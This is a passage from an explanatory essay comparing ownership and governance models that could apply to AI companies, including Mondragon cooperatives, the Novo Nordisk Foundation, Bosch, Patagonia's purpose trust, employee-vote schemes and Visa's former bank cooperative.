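Fagor Electrodomésticos, the first Mondragon cooperative and the group's largest industrial one, made cookers, fridges and washing machines. In 2005 it bought 90% of Brandt, a French competitor, for €162 million. Its members couldn't supply enough capital and its profits were too small, so it borrowed, and its debts rose to 81% of its assets.

Spain's housing market collapsed three years later, and demand for new kitchens fell with it. Fagor sold 41.8% fewer appliances in Spain in 2012 than in 2008, while Asian competitors pushed prices down. Fagor needed to cut production and move some of it to cheaper countries, but opposition to deep cuts slowed this down. By the end of 2012 its debts had reached 97% of its assets.

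Mondragon's other cooperatives tried to save Fagor. According to Arando and Arenaza Bengoa, group funds provided €300 million in capital, loans and guarantees. Members of nearby cooperatives cut their own pay by around 10%, and one executive estimated that each contributed between €15,000 and €26,000 in total. In May 2013 Mondragon's congress approved another fund to support a €70 million loan. Fagor asked for more that autumn, but the group refused, and Fagor went bankrupt in October.

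When Fagor closed, 1,895 members lost their jobs. Mondragon opened an employment office for them, moved many to other cooperatives and helped older ones retire early. Members also lost their capital in the business, and small outside investors lost money too. Fagor and its subsidiaries had employed an average of about 5,700 people in 2012, so most of its workers were not members and had no similar claim on the group's help.

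Arando and Arenaza Bengoa blame the market more than the cooperative form for Fagor's failure. Arenaza Bengoa works at Mondragon's university, and they interviewed the group's human resources staff, so their account of the rescue may favour the group. But ordinary appliance makers also failed or shrank in those years, and any company can make a bad acquisition, cooperative or not. Still, Fagor's members may have found it harder to close a plant where they or their neighbours worked, and some critics think the group's help hid how serious Fagor's trouble was.

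The group's support for Fagor was worth almost five times the €62 million that would go to public purposes from a tenth of its 2025 profit. Much of that support was loans and guarantees rather than gifts, but it is still a fair indication that members will give up a lot for people they know in the towns where they live.

Even that solidarity has limits, because cooperatives can vote to leave Mondragon. In December 2022 the members of Orona, which makes lifts, and Ulma, an industrial group, did so by large majorities. Both cooperatives were among Mondragon's most successful businesses and wanted more autonomy. Leaving also freed them from the duty to support cooperatives that were losing money. An AI cooperative that promised to share large profits with the world would need a rule to stop its members from voting to abandon that promise.

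### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a drug company

Novo Nordisk began with a licence to make insulin, which the Danish Nobel laureate August Krogh obtained in 1922 from the Toronto researchers who had just discovered how to use the hormone. Profits from the Danish business went to science. The present Foundation dates from 1989, when the rival insulin makers Novo and Nordisk merged, along with their foundations.

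The Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings, but has about 77% of the votes. Novo Nordisk has two classes of share. A shares carry ten times as many votes as B shares of the same face value. The A shares make up about 24% of the company's capital, and Novo Holdings has all of them, plus B shares worth another 4%. Its share of the votes is therefore:

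(10 × 24 + 4) ÷ (10 × 24 + 76) = 244 ÷ 316 = 77%

The Foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the A shares. Other investors cannot outvote it, however many B shares they buy.

Like the OpenAI Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has no owners. Its board members choose most of their successors, and employees of the group's companies elect the others. Patients, taxpayers and citizens' panels have no vote in the foundation's decisions. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises the foundation and can remove a board member for serious failings.

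The Foundation exists to give its companies a stable owner and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. In 2024 it awarded about DKK 10 billion in grants, or roughly $1.4 billion. Danish universities and hospitals receive much of its money, mostly for medical and biotechnology research. It has also paid for diabetes clinics, a quantum computing programme and most of Gefion, a Danish supercomputer for AI. Also in 2024, it joined the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, in a $300 million programme on health in poorer countries, each paying a third.

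Novo Holdings had assets of about DKK 1,060 billion (nearly $150 billion) at the end of 2024, so the grants came to about 1% of that. Danish law doesn't set a minimum percentage for grants. The OpenAI Foundation, which has similar wealth, planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, so its pace of spending is slow but not unusual for a charity that wants to keep its company.

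Novo Nordisk made a net profit of about DKK 101 billion in 2024, and the Foundation's grants equaled about a tenth of that. A tenth is also the minimum that Basque law requires from a cooperative. The comparison is loose because the Foundation also earns money from other investments. Still, the appointed trustees and the worker-members gave similar proportions to the public, and the trustees gave more than 20 times as much money because their company was much more profitable.

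### The Foundation replaces the company's board

By May 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen by more than half in a year, and its rival Eli Lilly was winning customers for weight-loss drugs. The company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The Foundation then asked for a larger change to the company's board than the directors would accept.

On 21 October Novo Nordisk's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would step down. Shareholders met on 14 November and elected the Foundation's candidates. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, also became the company's chair. The only shareholder-elected director who stayed was the head of Novo Holdings. The four directors elected by employees kept their seats.

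The change of directors at Novo Nordisk took less than four weeks. Investors who owned 72% of the company could object but couldn't stop it. Votes give a foundation real control, however, only if the people the company depends on don't have a better alternative elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit board had to take Altman back in 2023 because his staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft. Novo Nordisk's directors had no such following, and its laboratories and factories would have been much harder to move to a competitor.

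Because the dispute was about sales, not the public's interest, it gives no evidence that the Foundation would overrule the company to make insulin cheaper, for instance, if that reduced the Foundation's own income. Novo Nordisk's shares lost nearly half their value in Copenhagen during 2025, which shows how risky it is for a charity to keep most of its wealth in one company. A foundation that had promised to spend a fixed amount each year might have had to cut its grants or sell assets at a bad time.

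### Evidence from other foundation-owned companies

Denmark has many companies like this, including Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk, so researchers can compare them with others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. An earlier paper by Thomsen and Caspar Rose, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners did at least as well as the rest. These findings are hard to reconcile with the theory that a company needs owners who can profit personally from it.

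Some of these companies may have been better before a foundation owned them, because a founder is more likely to leave a foundation a successful business than a failing one. Low borrowing suits a brewer better than an AI developer in a race to build data centres. The studies measure how the companies perform, which is weak evidence of whether the foundations choose good grants. Christa Børsting and Thomsen found in 2017 that foundation-owned companies pay their employees somewhat better than other companies do, so part of the benefit goes to staff before any profit reaches a charity.

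In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen report that companies perform better when the foundation's board is more separate from the company's managers, for example because fewer people belong to both. A director who helped make a bad decision is poorly placed to judge it. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The overlap at Novo Nordisk grew in 2025, when Sørensen became chair of both the foundation and the company. This may have been useful in a crisis, but it leaves nobody senior at the foundation to judge him from outside.

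Bosch, the German engineering company, separates the money from the control. Its charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital and has no votes. A separate trust has 93% of the votes and almost none of the capital. The charity's board can concentrate on grants, and the people who run the trust don't get richer if the company pays a larger dividend. If the charity let a citizens' panel choose its grants, the panel couldn't interfere with how the company is run. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles the Bosch trust, but no charity owns most of Anthropic.

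### Councils, purpose trusts and employee votes for AI companies

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, proposes ways to bring other people into the governance of AI companies. One is a stakeholder council on which experts and members of the public would take turns serving. The company would send it the most divisive questions. Its decisions could be binding or advisory, and it could have a seat on the company's board or work under a contract, like the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions.

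The proposal is mostly about products and safety, so it doesn't say who would decide how the profits are used. A council could decide, but a single board seat wouldn't be enough, since the other directors could outvote it whenever they wanted to reinvest the money. A contract that gave the council a fixed share of the profits to allocate would be much more effective. If the company chose the council's members, though, the council would have the same weakness as OpenAI's 2025 advisers.

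Schneider, Siddarth and Stein also suggest a perpetual purpose trust, which holds a company's shares to serve a stated aim instead of particular people. In 2022, the founding family of Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, gave such a trust all the voting shares, 2% of the total, and gave the other 98% to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on the environment. Or an outside organisation could hold a "golden share", which would let it block specific breaches of the company's mission.

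They acknowledge that a trust usually needs a company with positive cash flow, that investors are wary of the form, and that a company that waits too long will need the agreement of powerful shareholders. Anthropic's positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 has eased the first difficulty. But at that rate, it would need about 190 years to buy out its shareholders at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Patagonia didn't need a buyout because the family that owned the company could give it away.

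Giving votes to employees is more practical, since they already exist as a group and know the company. Griffin (2025), in *Who should control AI?*, argues for boards that employees elect. Her main example is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose staff can hold shares with ten votes each. Under that arrangement, employees have a majority once they own more than 9.1% of the company. At the delivery company UPS, employees with about 15% of the shares have 64% of the votes, and outside investors have repeatedly failed to remove the extra votes.

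Griffin points out that employees have often exposed wrongdoing, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers and perhaps to give staff some seats, but a weaker reason to let them decide how the profits are used. The staff who forced Altman's return in 2023 had a great deal of money at stake, and Collective Intelligence Project writers warn that employees can't necessarily be relied on to serve the public when a small elite stands to gain so much. If OpenAI's engineers voted on whether the next $10 billion should go to their own shares or to malaria nets, they would find it hard, as anyone would, to set aside their own interest.

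### Members are not humanity

Cooperatives exist to serve their members, so members naturally vote in their own interest. Scholz and Tortorici, who are sympathetic to cooperatives, describe several cases of exclusion and inequality. In apartheid South Africa, white farmers' cooperatives with state support kept Black workers out of ownership. A survey of American worker cooperatives published in 2022 found that white men controlled a disproportionate share of the capital and leadership. People may also need savings to join, which excludes many of those a cooperative is supposed to help.

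A cooperative of users would include far more people than one of workers, but its members would have a direct interest in spending the profits on cheaper subscriptions. The Basque rule offers a partial solution. The law or the founding documents could reserve half of an AI cooperative's surplus for people outside it, so that members would vote only on the other half. But someone other than the members would then have to decide how to use the outsiders' half.

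### The cost of frontier AI

Raising enough money is the more immediate obstacle. Mondragon's businesses together invested €406 million in 2025. OpenAI raised $122 billion, more than 250 times as much, in a single funding round in March 2026. To match that round, each of Mondragon's 71,400 workers would have to contribute about $1.7 million.

A cooperative of 800 million people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, would need only about $150 from each. Even that would be hard to raise, because most of them pay nothing for the service now and would be investing in a risky business for a limited return and one vote among 800 million. Cooperative members can also usually get their capital back when they leave, and a company can't fund a ten-year building programme with money that its members may withdraw after one bad year.

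Outside investors could supply the capital without getting votes. Basque law lets cooperatives sell securities that pay according to results but carry no vote in the assembly. OpenAI raised money on similar terms, since its capped-profit investors had no vote on management. Those investors still gained influence as the company came to depend on them, and an AI cooperative with the same need for money would probably come under the same pressure.

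Scholz and Tortorici accept that cooperatives can't match the big AI companies soon. They propose that cooperatives share computing power, build on open-source models and partner with city governments, unions and public funds. Transkribus, a cooperative whose AI reads historical handwriting, shows that this can work for a specialised tool. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lina Srivastava asks foundations and investors to give such groups long-term funding with few conditions. The OpenAI Foundation could easily afford this. Its funding would create some useful cooperatives, but none would earn the enormous profits at issue.

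### Visa's banks sell their cooperative

Visa is the best evidence that a cooperative can build something large and expensive. Bank of America launched a credit card in 1958 and licensed it to other banks, which were reluctant to depend on a competitor. Dee Hock, who worked for one of those banks, persuaded Bank of America to hand the system over in 1970 to a new company owned jointly by the banks. Collective Intelligence Project writers say this shared ownership created the trust that let credit cards spread. Thousands of competing banks could rely on the same network because none of them controlled it.

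The banks shared a payment network because each needed one and couldn't build it alone, so the arrangement didn't depend on their generosity to one another. This suggests that joint ownership could work for AI if the members are institutions. Hospitals, universities or national governments have far more capital than individuals and could jointly own a model or the data centres that run it.

But shopkeepers and cardholders weren't members. Retailers sued over the fees and rules the banks' network imposed, and in 2003 Visa agreed to pay about $2 billion to settle one of these cases. The network's cooperative structure made little difference to the people who paid the fees. An AI company owned by a few hundred hospitals might serve them well and overcharge everybody else.

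The cooperative also didn't last. The member banks faced more lawsuits, and their business had become extremely valuable, so they turned Visa into an ordinary company and sold shares to the public in March 2008. The sale raised nearly $18 billion, the largest in American history at the time. Much of the money went to the banks, which gave them a strong reason to vote for it.

Basque law removes most of that temptation. When a cooperative closes, its members get back their own capital and their share of any reserves that its rules allow them to divide. Whatever remains goes to a public council that promotes cooperatives. Mondragon workers who vote to wind up a successful business therefore can't take the rest of the reserves that earlier generations built. Visa's banks faced no such rule, and neither did OpenAI's investors and staff when they gave up the caps on their returns.
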